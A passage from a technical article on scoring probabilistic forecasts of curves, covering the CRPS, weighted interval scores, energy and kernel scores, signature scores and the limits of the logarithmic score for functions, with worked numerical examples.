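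The third form uses quantiles. The quantile at level α is the value q for which the forecast gives probability α to outcomes at or below q. The quantile score is α(y − q) if the outcome y is above q and (1 − α)(q − y) if it is below. At the 90% level, an outcome above the quantile is penalized nine times as heavily per unit of distance as one below it. The CRPS is twice the quantile score integrated over all levels from 0 to 1.

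Integrating the Brier score over all thresholds gives the same total as integrating twice the quantile score over all levels, because both integrate the same weights over the same region. The region lies between the forecast's cumulative distribution function F and the step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. A point at height α has weight 2α to the left of the outcome and 2(1 − α) to the right. Integrating the weights vertically at threshold z gives the Brier score there, which is F(z)² to the left of the outcome and (1 − F(z))² to the right. Integrating them horizontally at height α gives twice the quantile score at level α. *Interpretable random forest models through forward variable selection* (2020) proves the same identity with integration by parts.

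### A calculation by hand

Suppose three ensemble members forecast 1, 3 and 8 degrees at one height, and the balloon measures 4 degrees. The threshold form needs only three ranges, because the Brier score is zero for thresholds below 1 and above 8 degrees.

| Thresholds | Forecast probability F(z) | 1{y ≤ z} | Brier score | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2 | 2/9 |
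| 3 to 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 4 to 8 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 4 | 4/9 |

The total is 10/9, or about 1.11 degrees. In the distance form, the members are 3, 1 and 4 degrees from the outcome, a mean distance of 8/3. The nine ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, have a mean distance of 28/9. Subtracting half of that, 14/9, from 8/3 again gives 10/9. In the quantile form, each member is the forecast quantile for a third of the levels. The integrals over the three thirds are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/9. Their sum is 5/9, and doubling it gives 10/9.

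The ensemble mean is exactly 4, so its squared error is zero. The CRPS still charges 1.11 degrees because the members are spread out.

For large ensembles, comparing all pairs is slow. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, a guide to their software package, instead sort the m members and use

CRPS = (2/m²) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y)(m·1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + ½),

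where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest member. A 51-member ensemble then needs 51 terms instead of 2,601 distances. Both formulas treat the members as the entire forecast distribution, which slightly penalises small ensembles unless the evaluator corrects for it.

### From one point to the whole curve

For a curve with values y₁, …, y_d on a grid, the pointwise score is

Σ wᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ, yᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the marginal distribution at point i and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and usually add up to 1. Equal weights give the plain average. If the curve is continuous, an integral over height or time replaces the sum.

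The pointwise score is proper because it is a weighted sum of proper scores. The true marginal distribution minimises the expected CRPS at each point, and the true joint distribution has the true marginal at every point. If all the weights are positive, a forecast minimises the expected score exactly when all its marginals are correct, so the score is strictly proper for the set of marginals but proper, not strictly proper, for the whole curve.

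The evaluator must choose the weights without knowing the outcome, because giving extra weight to points where the observed curve turned out high would reward exaggeration, just as scoring only the extreme cases does.

### Spacing and units

Grid points are often unevenly spaced, so a plain average gives the most weight to the part of the curve with the densest grid. Quadrature weights, which are used to approximate an integral by a sum, correct this. The trapezoidal rule gives each interior point half the distance between its neighbours, and each end point half the distance to its only neighbour. For heights of 0, 100, 200 and 1,000 metres, the weights are 5%, 10%, 45% and 40%. If the CRPS at these heights is 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 degrees, the plain average is 1.13 degrees and the weighted average is 0.68 degrees.

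Scores for global weather forecasts need a similar correction because the cells of a latitude–longitude grid shrink towards the poles. At 60 degrees, they cover half as much area as at the equator. *ForcingDAS* (2026), a machine-learning method for combining model states with observations, computes the CRPS for each cell and then takes a latitude-weighted mean.

The CRPS has the units of the quantity it scores, so the sum of a temperature's CRPS in degrees Celsius and a humidity's CRPS in per cent changes if the temperature is converted to Fahrenheit. The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a typical size, such as its standard deviation in past records. Multiplying the forecast and the outcome by a positive number multiplies the CRPS by the same number, so dividing a quantity by a fixed s > 0 is equivalent to weighting its score by 1/s.

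### Points with different variances

Even when all points have the same units, some are harder to predict than others. For a normal forecast that matches the true distribution, the expected CRPS is σ/√π, or about 0.56 standard deviations. Points with a large variance therefore tend to dominate the average.

In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) compare two outcomes with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1 and find that the average CRPS is much more sensitive to relative errors in the more variable one. Making the forecast three times too wide for the steady outcome adds 0.027 to its expected CRPS, while making it only one and a half times too wide for the variable outcome adds 0.028. A forecaster could be badly wrong about all the steady points of a curve and still get a better average CRPS than another forecaster by doing slightly better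 on the variable ones.

A fixed rescaling helps if the variances differ between points in the same way every day. If they also change from day to day, an evaluator might be tempted to divide each CRPS by the standard deviation of that day's forecast, but this makes the score improper. When the true standard deviation is 1, the divided score averages 0.56 for the honest forecast and 0.28 for one that is three times too wide. Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS solves the problem by adding a term that penalises the extra width. With lower values better, it is

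E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

This score is proper, and small relative errors cost the same at every scale.

Whether equal relative errors should count equally depends on the purpose. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases in counties of different sizes, where treating relative errors equally would put more weight on each person in a small county. A grid operator may likewise prefer the ordinary CRPS, because the same relative error involves more power at noon, when solar output is high, than at dawn.

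### Scoring on a log scale

Scale is an especially severe problem for epidemic curves, which can grow a hundredfold within weeks. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends also scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. The CRPS of the logarithms roughly measures relative error. It also measures errors in the growth rate, because getting the average growth rate over t days wrong by ε makes the logarithm wrong by tε.

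Suppose cases stay level at 100 a day. One forecaster expects them to grow at a rate of 0.1 a day and another expects them to shrink at the same rate. Fourteen days ahead, the first forecasts 406 cases and the second 25, so their absolute errors are 306 and 75. Overestimating the growth rate therefore gives a larger error on the ordinary scale than underestimating it by the same amount. On a log scale both errors are 1.4.

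Bosse and colleagues compared scores on the ordinary and log scales for forecasts that seven models submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub between March 2021 and December 2022, covering cases and deaths in 32 places. On the ordinary scale, the penalty grew roughly as the median forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89, so ten times as many expected cases meant about seven times the penalty. Taking logarithms removed nearly all of this dependence. Missing a peak affected scores less on the log scale, and missing an upswing from low numbers affected them more. The Hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales, but the relative skill of several other models changed considerably.

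Counts can be zero, which has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to all forecasts and outcomes. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest places received the most weight, and adding a very large constant gave results similar to those on the ordinary scale.

To score on a log scale, the evaluator has to take the logarithm of the forecasts and outcomes before computing the CRPS, because taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself gives an improper score. In Bosse and colleagues' simulation, overconfident models got the best scores when the logarithm was taken afterward. Dividing by population or by past observations is allowed, since both are known in advance. Dividing by the later outcome can make the score improper.

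### Forecasts issued as quantiles

Many epidemic forecasters publish quantiles instead of ensembles. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score them. A central prediction interval at level 1 − α runs from the quantile l at level α/2 to the quantile u at level 1 − α/2. Its interval score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. The *weighted interval score* combines K such intervals with the median m:

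WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ) / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval. Multiplying an interval score by α/2 gives exactly the sum of the quantile scores at its two ends. The WIS is therefore twice the average quantile score over the 2K + 1 quantiles, which approximates the third form of the CRPS.

Suppose the median forecast is 60 hospital admissions, the 50% interval runs from 45 to 75 and the 80% interval from 30 to 100, and 110 people are admitted. Both intervals have an interval score of 170. The WIS is (25 + 0.25 × 170 + 0.1 × 170) / 2.5 = 33.8. The widths of the intervals account for 5.8 of this and underprediction for 28, so the forecaster can see that the main problem was that the forecast was too low.

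US forecasts of COVID-19 used 11 intervals and the median, or 23 quantiles. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in its field. Bracher and colleagues compared two models of the 2016/17 influenza season whose intervals had similar widths. The first had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points and the second 0.35. The difference came almost entirely from the second model's intervals missing the outcome more often and by more.

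The CRPS and the WIS reward forecasts for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with mean 60 and standard deviation 31 with a sharper one with mean 80 and standard deviation 27, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to 190 and slightly favours the first forecast, which has the heavier tail. The WIS, for which lower values are better, favours the second forecast, with 88.9 against 105.3 for the first (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). If the numbers are hospital beds, the second forecast was more useful, because its 95% quantile was 128 beds and the first one's was 118.

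The same scoring works for curves over something other than time. *Dynamic principal component regression for forecasting functional time series* (Shang, 2019) treats Japan's death rates as a curve over age and gives a separate prediction interval at each of 101 ages. An evaluator could score each interval and average over the ages, preferably on a log scale, because death rates are far higher at 90 than at 10. For forecasts over several weeks, Bracher and colleagues advise averaging scores separately for each week ahead, because later weeks tend to have larger scores and can dominate the total.

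### What the marginals leave out

Forecasts A and B from the earlier example both have the values 1 and −1 at every point, with equal probability. The members are on average 1 away from the outcome and 1 away from each other, so the CRPS is 1 − ½ = 0.5. Both forecasts get this score at all four points for every outcome possible under either forecast, so scoring more cases cannot distinguish them.

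*A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* gives a more realistic example. Eleven members forecast a river's flow over ten days. They agree roughly on the total volume but disagree about the day of the peak. A second, artificial ensemble takes the lowest value on each day as its first member, the next lowest as its second, and so on. The daily CRPS is the same for both ensembles and ranges from 15 to 45 cubic metres per second. For the total flow, the CRPS is 127 for the original ensemble and 438 for the artificial one. The artificial members are high or low on all ten days, so that ensemble greatly overstates the uncertainty about the volume.

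Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, prove that this is a limit of the marginals themselves. For any continuous marginal distributions at two or more points, at least two joint distributions share those marginals but give different probabilities to events that depend on the whole path. A short version of the proof uses two points. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the first value be the quantile of its marginal distribution at level U. The second value is the quantile of its own marginal at level U in one joint distribution and at level 1 − U in the other. Both joint distributions have the same marginals because 1 − U is also uniform. The probability that both values exceed their medians is one half in the first case and zero in the second. For a longer curve, the remaining values can be drawn independently in both cases.

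Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of a risk manager who wants the probability that a portfolio will lose more than 5% over five days. Suppose each day's loss is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2%, and the five losses are jointly normal with the same correlation between any two days.

| Correlation between days | Probability of losing more than 5% over five days |
|---|---|
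| −0.25 | 0% |
| 0 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 1 | 31% |

All four forecasts have the same CRPS on every day, even though they differ in the correlation between days. At a correlation of −0.25 the week's losses and gains cancel exactly, while at a correlation of 1 a bad day always falls in a bad week.

The limit matters in practice because many forecasting models issue only marginals or point forecasts. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed 53 time-series foundation models, which are trained on many different series so that they can forecast new ones without retraining. Of these, 28 issue only point forecasts, 7 issue a parametric distribution for each step, such as a normal distribution, 7 issue quantiles and 11 issue complete paths. Some of these classifications are debatable. DeepAR, for example, counts as parametric, although it produces complete paths by drawing a value for one step and using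 it to predict the next.

Developers also have a reason to give up paths. The first version of Chronos, a foundation model from Amazon, produced paths, but its successors produce quantiles. Their developers report that they are more accurate and much faster. A benchmark that averages the CRPS or the quantile score over the steps would reflect the gain in accuracy but not the lost information about dependence between steps.

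### When pointwise scoring is enough

Pointwise scores are the right choice when every decision depends on a single point. Perez-Diaz and colleagues mention a manufacturer who sets off an alarm when a furnace's temperature leaves its expected range in any minute, and a telecom operator who adjusts capacity separately for each interval.

Pointwise scores suffice for the expected total over a period, which is the sum of the expected values whatever the dependence between points, but not for the uncertainty about that total. Perez-Diaz and colleagues list sums over a period among the tasks for which pointwise scores suffice, but their own example of the five-day loss shows that this does not hold for the uncertainty. A shop that orders stock for a holiday week usually needs to know how high demand might go as well as its average.

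Pointwise scores are also a useful first check when decisions depend on the whole curve, because if the marginal distribution is wrong at any point, the joint distribution is wrong too. Plotting the average CRPS along the curve shows where a forecast does badly, but not why, since bias, too much spread and too little spread can all raise the score. The evaluator should therefore also plot the average error of the ensemble mean and the spread of the members.

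A small pointwise advantage can be misleading when forecasts differ in the dependence between points. Suppose the outcomes come from A, and a third forecast consists of A's two members, each raised by 0.1. Its average CRPS is 0.55 per point, while B's is 0.50. An evaluator who looked only at these averages would choose B, whose zigzag curves never occur.

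## Scoring a curve as a single object

The distance form of the CRPS, E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, uses only distances between values. An evaluator can therefore score a whole curve by replacing distances between numbers with distances between curves. This score separates forecasts A and B, and it works for functions as well as for values on a grid.

### The energy score

Let ‖a − b‖ be the distance between two curves. With X and X′ drawn from the forecast F as before, the *energy score* is

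ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

For curves on a grid, the energy score usually uses the Euclidean distance between curves a and b, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². With one grid point, the score is the CRPS. If the forecast is a single curve, the score is the distance from that curve to the outcome.

In the four-point example, the outcome is 1 at every point.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances from the two members to the outcome | 0 and 4 | 2.83 and 2.83 |
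| Mean distance to the outcome | 2 | 2.83 |
| Mean distance between members, including each with itself | 2 | 2 |
| Energy score | 1.00 | 1.83 |

A and B are equally spread out, so their energy scores differ only because of their distances to the outcome. If A is the true distribution, A scores 1.00 and B scores 1.83 for both possible outcomes. If B is true, the scores swap. The energy score also corrects the misleading comparison between B and the copy of A with every member raised by 0.1. When the outcomes come from A, the raised copy scores 1.10 on average and B scores 1.83.

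The energy score depends on the joint distribution because the Euclidean distance combines all the points. For any weights u₁, …, u_d whose squares add up to 1, each curve has a weighted sum Σuᵢaᵢ. The absolute difference between two curves' weighted sums, averaged over all such weights, is proportional to the Euclidean distance between the curves, so the energy score is proportional to the average CRPS of these sums. The pointwise score uses only the d sums that put all the weight on one point.

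With a weight of ½ at every point, the outcome's weighted sum is 2. A's weighted sum is either 2 or −2, which gives a CRPS of 1, while B's is always 0, which gives a CRPS of 2. The distributions of all the weighted sums determine the joint distribution, so the energy score is strictly proper for curves on a grid, provided the forecasts have finite expected distances.

*Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021) generalizes the score by raising each distance to a power β between 0 and 2. At β = 2 the score would become the squared error of the ensemble mean, and A and B would both get 4. At β = 1.5 they get 2.00 and 2.76, and at β = 0.5 they get 0.50 and 1.18. A smaller β also allows forecasts with heavier tails, since only the expected value of ‖X‖^β has to be finite. Evaluators mostly use β = 1, which keeps the score in the units of the distance.

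### From a grid to a function

For a function f of time or height, the sum of squares becomes an integral, ‖f‖ = (∫ f(t)² dt)^½. The functions for which ‖f‖ is finite form a *separable Hilbert space*, a space with lengths and angles, possibly of infinite dimension, in which a countable set of functions comes arbitrarily close to every function.

A grid only approximates the integral, so the evaluator needs the quadrature weights from the previous section:

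‖a − b‖ = √Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)².

Without weights, the energy score grows with the square root of the number of points. Repeating every value in the four-point example 100 times raises the unweighted scores from 1.00 and 1.83 to 10.0 and 18.3, although the curves have the same shape. With weights that add up to 1, the scores are 0.50 and 0.91 on both grids.

The extra factor cancels in a skill score if all the forecasts are on the same evenly spaced grid, but not if the grids differ. In one experiment in *Probabilistic Neural Operators for Functional Uncertainty Quantification*, Bülte, Scholl and Kutyniok (2025) trained models on a 64 × 64 grid and tested them on a 128 × 128 grid. For the same error, an unweighted distance would have been about twice as large on the test grid as on the training grid.

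On an uneven grid, the weights can also change which forecast is closer to the outcome. The heights in the previous section, 0, 100, 200 and 1,000 metres, have weights of 5%, 10%, 45% and 40%. One forecast profile is 2 degrees too warm at the lowest two heights and correct above. Another is 2 degrees too warm only at 1,000 metres. The first is farther from the outcome by plain distance (2.83 against 2.00) but closer by weighted distance (0.77 against 1.26), because the point at 1,000 metres represents a much deeper layer of air than the lowest two points together.

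### What different distances penalise

The evaluator can adapt the distance to the errors that matter. The table compares four distances for four error curves, each the difference between a forecast curve and the outcome. In the displaced spike example, the forecast has a spike of height 2 at point 2 and the outcome has the same spike at point 3.

| Error curve | Plain | Points 1 and 2 weighted four times | Including the slope | Smoothed |
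|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 2.65 |
| Zigzag (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2.00 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Spike missing or invented (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.46 | 2.00 |
| Displaced spike (0, 2, −2, 0) | 2.83 | 4.47 | 5.66 | 2.00 |

The plain distance ignores the order of the points, so it gives the same value for an offset and a zigzag of the same size. Weights can emphasise part of the curve, such as the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

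The slope version adds the squared differences between the two curves' steps from point to point to the sum of squares. For functions, the squared distance is ∫(f − g)² dt + L² ∫(f′ − g′)² dt, where the length L converts slopes into the units of the curve and sets their weight. This suits a user who cares whether a profile has an inversion, but it increases the penalty for forecasting an inversion at slightly the wrong height. Measurement noise also has a larger effect. If each temperature has an independent error of 0.1 degrees and the points are 10 metres apart, the slopes have errors of about 1.4 degrees per 100 metres, which is larger than the atmosphere's usual cooling with height.

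The smoothed distance does the opposite. Ziegel, Ginsbourger and Dümbgen (2022), in *Characteristic kernels on Hilbert spaces, Banach spaces, and on sets of measures*, study distances of the form

√∫∫ k₁(s, t) (f(s) − g(s)) (f(t) − g(t)) ds dt,

where k₁ says how strongly errors at two points combine. In the table, k₁ is 1 for a point with itself, ½ for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Neighbouring errors of opposite sign partly cancel, so displacing a spike costs no more than missing it. This reduces the double penalty, at the price of a low penalty for a zigzag. Ziegel and colleagues require the double integral to be positive for every error curve except zero, which ensures that no error disappears completely.

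Some natural distances do not make the energy score strictly proper. With the sum of absolute differences, Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|, the energy score equals the sum of the pointwise CRPS values, so A and B both get 2. Waghmare and Ziegel include this case in their range of strictly proper energy scores, but the example of A and B shows that it has to be excluded.

Using the largest gap between two curves at any point as the distance is worse, because the score is then not even proper. Suppose a curve has three points and the outcome is (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, −1), (0, −1, 1) or (0, −1, −1), each with probability ¼. The honest forecast scores 0.75 on average, where lower is better. A forecast that gives equal probability to (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), neither of which can happen, always scores 0.50. It scores better because each of its curves is 1 away from every possible outcome, while any two possible outcomes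 are 2 apart. With the Euclidean distance, the honest forecast scores better, at 0.85 against 1.23.

### Kernel scores

The energy score belongs to a larger family that starts from similarity instead of distance. A *kernel* k(x, x′) measures how similar two curves are. It must be symmetric, and Σaᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) must never be negative, whatever the curves and the weights aᵢ. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, write the *kernel score* as

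S_k(F, y) = ½ E k(X, X′) + ½ k(y, y) − E k(X, y).

The first term raises the penalty when the ensemble members resemble each other, and the last term lowers it when they resemble the outcome. Setting k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖ gives the energy score, because the norms of the individual curves cancel.

As in the CRPS, the term that compares members with each other stops a forecaster from gaining by false certainty. Suppose the outcome is a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The average similarity to the outcome is 0.58 for a forecast of the true distribution and 0.71 for a forecast that is certain of 0. But the full kernel score, for which lower is better, is 0.21 for the true distribution and 0.29 for the certain forecast.

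A kernel score is also half the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome when both are represented as points in a space of functions. Each curve x is represented by the function k(x, ·), which gives its similarity to every curve. A forecast is represented by its *kernel mean embedding*, the average of these functions over the forecast distribution. For an ensemble, this is the average over the members.

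Steinwart and Ziegel (2017), in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*, prove that for a forecast P and a true distribution Q,

S_k(P, Q) − S_k(Q, Q) = ½ ‖Φ(P) − Φ(Q)‖²,

where Φ(P) and Φ(Q) are the embeddings. A squared distance is never negative, so every kernel score is proper. The score is strictly proper if and only if different distributions always have different embeddings. A bounded kernel with this property is *characteristic*.

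The kernel Σxᵢxᵢ′ fails this condition. Its embedding contains only the mean of the forecast, so A and B have the same embedding and the same score. Under the energy score, their embeddings differ and the right-hand side of the formula is 0.83, the gap between 1.00 and 1.83.

The formula is symmetric in P and Q, so forecasting B when A is true worsens the expected score by as much as forecasting A when B is true. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper scores with this symmetry.

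The squared distance also explains why a weighted mixture of forecasts never has a worse kernel score than the weighted average of the separate scores, whatever the outcome. Allen and colleagues prove this result. For example, an equal mixture of A and B has an energy score of 1.21, while the average of their scores is 1.41. The best single forecast can still beat the mixture, as A does here.

### Choosing the scale of a kernel

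The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)) is a common alternative to the energy kernel. It is bounded, so one outlying curve cannot produce a very large penalty. But the evaluator must choose the length ℓ, the distance over which similarity fades. The table shows average scores for three forecasts when A is the true distribution.

| Length ℓ | A | A raised by 0.1 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
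| 1 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.732 |
| 4 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.00495 | 0.00500 | 0.00500 |

At ℓ = 0.1, a member that is slightly wrong everywhere counts as almost entirely wrong. At ℓ = 20, the score depends almost only on the forecast mean, and B does about as well as the raised copy of A. The score is strictly proper at every length, so strict propriety is no guide to choosing one. An evaluator can set ℓ near the typical distance between past curves, as long as the choice does not depend on the outcomes to be scored.

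The energy score has no such length. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that multiplying the forecast and the outcome by a positive constant c multiplies the energy score by c^β, so a change of units never changes how forecasts rank.

### What is proved for functions

A result proved for every finite grid may not hold for functions. Many results on characteristic kernels assume that the outcome space is locally compact, and infinite-dimensional function spaces are not. Steinwart and Ziegel analyse compact spaces in detail, which helps with forecasts on a sphere but not with curves in general.

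Hayati, Fukumizu and Parvardeh (2020), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Probability Measures*, prove that a continuous characteristic kernel exists on every infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space. They also show that the Gaussian kernel distinguishes any two Gaussian distributions over functions, and derive the embedding of such distributions in closed form. An evaluator can therefore compute the kernel score of a Gaussian process forecast from its mean and covariance without drawing an ensemble.

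Ziegel and colleagues prove that the Gaussian kernel distinguishes all probability distributions on such a space. They expand each function in a basis. If two distributions have the same embedding, the first n coefficients have the same joint distribution under both, for every n. These joint distributions determine the distribution of the whole function, so the two distributions are equal. The result extends to all mixtures of Gaussian kernels with different length scales.

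They also cover distances other than the Euclidean one. For the distance (∫|f − g|^p dt)^(1/p), the kernel that decays exponentially with distance is characteristic when 1 < p ≤ 2. At p = 1, the distance is the sum of absolute differences, which failed above. When the distance is the largest gap between two continuous functions, they cite a result that none of the usual decreasing functions of the distance gives a valid kernel.

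Bülte and colleagues prove that the energy score is strictly proper on every separable Hilbert space, for forecasts whose expected distance from zero is finite. Their proof combines three known results: the distance on such a space has strong negative type, so the energy kernel distinguishes distributions, and Steinwart and Ziegel's theorem then gives strict propriety. The proof also covers the distance that includes the slope, because functions with square-integrable slopes form a Hilbert space too.

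These theorems concern the average score under an exact distance. On a grid, the evaluator can detect only differences between the joint distributions at the grid points, and may need many forecasts to establish a very small difference in the average score.

### Scores based on the signature of a path

Bonnier and Oberhauser (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules, Gradients, Divergences, and Entropies for Paths and Time Series*, object to turning a curve over time into a list of values. Curves sampled at different times produce lists of different lengths, and comparing lists matches values at the same clock time even when only the order of events matters. A word, for example, has the same meaning whether it is spoken quickly or slowly.

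Each path can be described by its *signature*, a sequence of integrals that record how its coordinates change together. For a path with coordinates x₁ and x₂, the first level contains the total change in each. The second contains integrals such as ∫(x₁(t) − x₁(0)) dx₂(t), whose values depend on which coordinate changed first. Running the path faster or slower leaves all these integrals unchanged. Joining the observations by straight lines gives a path from any sampling grid, so hourly records can be compared with ten-minute ones.

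When applied directly to a curve with a single value at each time, the signature depends only on the difference between the curve's end and start values, because movements that the path exactly retraces cancel out. An epidemic that rises from 0 to 4,000 cases and falls back to 0 therefore has the same signature as no epidemic.

When timing matters, Bonnier and Oberhauser add time as a second coordinate. The signature's second level then contains the area under the curve, which for an epidemic is the total number of cases, and the third level contains information about when they occurred. The signature still omits the starting value, so an evaluator who cares about it has to add it, for instance by starting every path at 0. The units of time also affect the score, because they change the size of every integral that involves time.

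One kernel score is the squared distance between the outcome's signature and the members' average signature. Bonnier and Oberhauser propose an alternative based on the algebra of signatures, in which joining two paths multiplies their signatures and reversing a path inverts its signature. They multiply m⁻¹ by the outcome's signature, where m is a central value, instead of subtracting m from the signature. For each forecast, they choose the m that minimises the expected loss, and the score is the loss at the outcome with that m.

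The resulting score is proper, but it depends on the forecast only through m, so it is strictly proper only for a class of forecasts in which m determines the distribution. Average signatures do not always determine the distribution either. Bonnier and Oberhauser give the example of geometric Brownian motion, a standard model of share prices, whose average signature does not identify its distribution. A normalised signature avoids this problem.

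Simple curves require little computation. The amount grows in proportion to the number of time points, and the first few levels of integrals usually suffice because the integrals shrink quickly at higher levels. A curve with time as its second coordinate has 30 integrals up to level four.

### Why the logarithmic score fails for functions

The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p is the forecast density and y is the observed outcome. A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it needs a reference measure of size. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore define the score only for distributions that all have densities relative to the same measure.

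Spaces of functions have no natural equivalent of volume. Hayati and colleagues cite the result that an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space has no useful measure that is finite on small regions and unchanged by shifting. This is because a ball of radius 1 in such a space contains infinitely many separate balls of radius ¼, one along each perpendicular direction. If they all have the same positive volume, the large ball has infinite volume.

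A restricted set of forecasts can still have a common reference. Brownian motion is a random curve whose changes over separate intervals are independent and normal, with variance proportional to the interval's length. For example, two forecasts of Brownian motion with the same scale but different constant drifts have densities relative to each other. If the true scale is 1 and the drift over the whole period is wrong by 0.5, the expected extra penalty is 0.125 on any evenly spaced grid.

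But if the two forecasts differ in scale, neither has a density with respect to the other. The sum of the squared changes of a Brownian curve over a period of length 1 approaches the square of its scale as the grid becomes finer. A forecast with scale 1 therefore gives probability 1 to the set of curves for which this sum tends to 1, and a forecast with scale 1.1 gives probability 1 to the set for which it tends to 1.21. These sets don't overlap, so each forecast gives probability 0 to the other's set, and the two distributions are called *mutually singular*.

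On a finite grid, the problem appears as a penalty that grows without limit. If the forecast scale is s times the true one, the expected extra penalty for each change, or increment, is

log s + 1/(2s²) − ½,

which is 0.0085 for s = 1.1.

| Number of increments | Extra penalty, scale 10% too large | Extra penalty, drift wrong by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0085 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 85 | 0.125 |

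With 10,000 increments, a 10% error in scale gives a penalty of 85, which means that the forecast density at the observed curve is typically about 10³⁷ times too low. A drift that is wrong by 5 gives a penalty of only 12.5, even though it shifts the curve's final value by five standard deviations.

If the curve is Brownian down to the finest interval, 10,000 increments do show that the scale is wrong. But real instruments smooth and round their measurements, so on a fine grid the logarithmic score may mainly reflect the instrument.

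The energy score has the opposite weakness and can change too little in response to forecast errors. For Brownian curves without drift, a forecast scale that is 10% too large raises the expected energy score by only 0.24%, no matter how fine the grid is. Steinwart and Ziegel prove more generally that, when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, distributions can be far apart in *total variation* (the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event) even though their embeddings are arbitrarily close.

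### Fixing a grid or a basis

An evaluator can still use the logarithmic score by fixing a grid in advance, because the values at a finite number of points can have an ordinary joint density. The score is then strictly proper for the joint distribution at those points, but the relative size of different penalties depends on how many points there are. Dividing the total by the number of increments does not remove this dependence, because the penalty for the wrong scale is then 0.0085 on every grid, while the penalty for the wrong drift falls from 0.125 with one increment to 0.0000125 with 10,000.

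Ensembles are difficult to score in practice because a set of curves has no density until the evaluator fits one. Even a normal distribution fitted to 51 members at ECMWF's 137 levels has no density, since 51 curves can vary around their mean in at most 50 directions. The evaluator would have to use fewer levels or assume a simpler covariance.

Adding up the logarithmic scores of the separate points avoids fitting a covariance, but treats the points as independent. Hayati and colleagues describe a regression method that builds its likelihood this way and cite a simulation study in which the method's hypothesis tests performed poorly. As a forecast score, the sum also has the main fault of the average CRPS, which is that it depends only on the marginal distributions.

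Another option is to represent each curve by a few coefficients. Aurore Delaigle and Peter Hall expand a random function in the patterns that account for most of its variance. They then approximate the log probability that the function falls within a small ball around a given curve by summing the log densities of the first h coefficients. Hayati and colleagues object that the accuracy of this approximation depends on the distribution, so it cannot be used to compare distributions.

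An evaluator avoids that objection by scoring only the first h coefficients and using the same patterns for every forecast. The logarithmic score is then strictly proper for those coefficients. However, the penalty for a Brownian scale that is 10% too large is 0.0085h, so it still depends on h, and errors in the remaining coefficients do not affect the score.

### Training models that output functions

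Neural operators are neural networks that map one function to another, such as a fluid's present state to its later state. They usually give a single prediction, but Bülte and colleagues train them to produce ensembles by minimising the energy score. For each training case, the network generates several outputs, and the score is their average distance from the true function minus half the average distance between different outputs.

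They test two ways of generating the ensemble. One uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network for each member. The other predicts a mean and a standard deviation at each point and draws from the resulting normal distribution. They compare these with a network that has a single output and with two methods that add uncertainty to a network trained without it. The table gives average energy scores, with each problem on its own scale.

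| Problem | Single output | Trained on energy score, dropout | Trained on energy score, normal | Dropout added afterwards | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through a porous material | 0.097 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| Chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | 0.903 | 0.620 | 0.608 | 0.754 | 0.733 |
| Water on a rotating sphere, 1 hour ahead | 0.315 | 0.222 | 0.274 | 0.237 | 0.316 |
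| Water on a rotating sphere, 10 hours ahead | 0.922 | 0.992 | 0.954 | about 750,000 | 1.261 |
| Surface temperature over Europe | 0.0250 | 0.0174 | 0.0187 | 0.0202 | 0.0195 |

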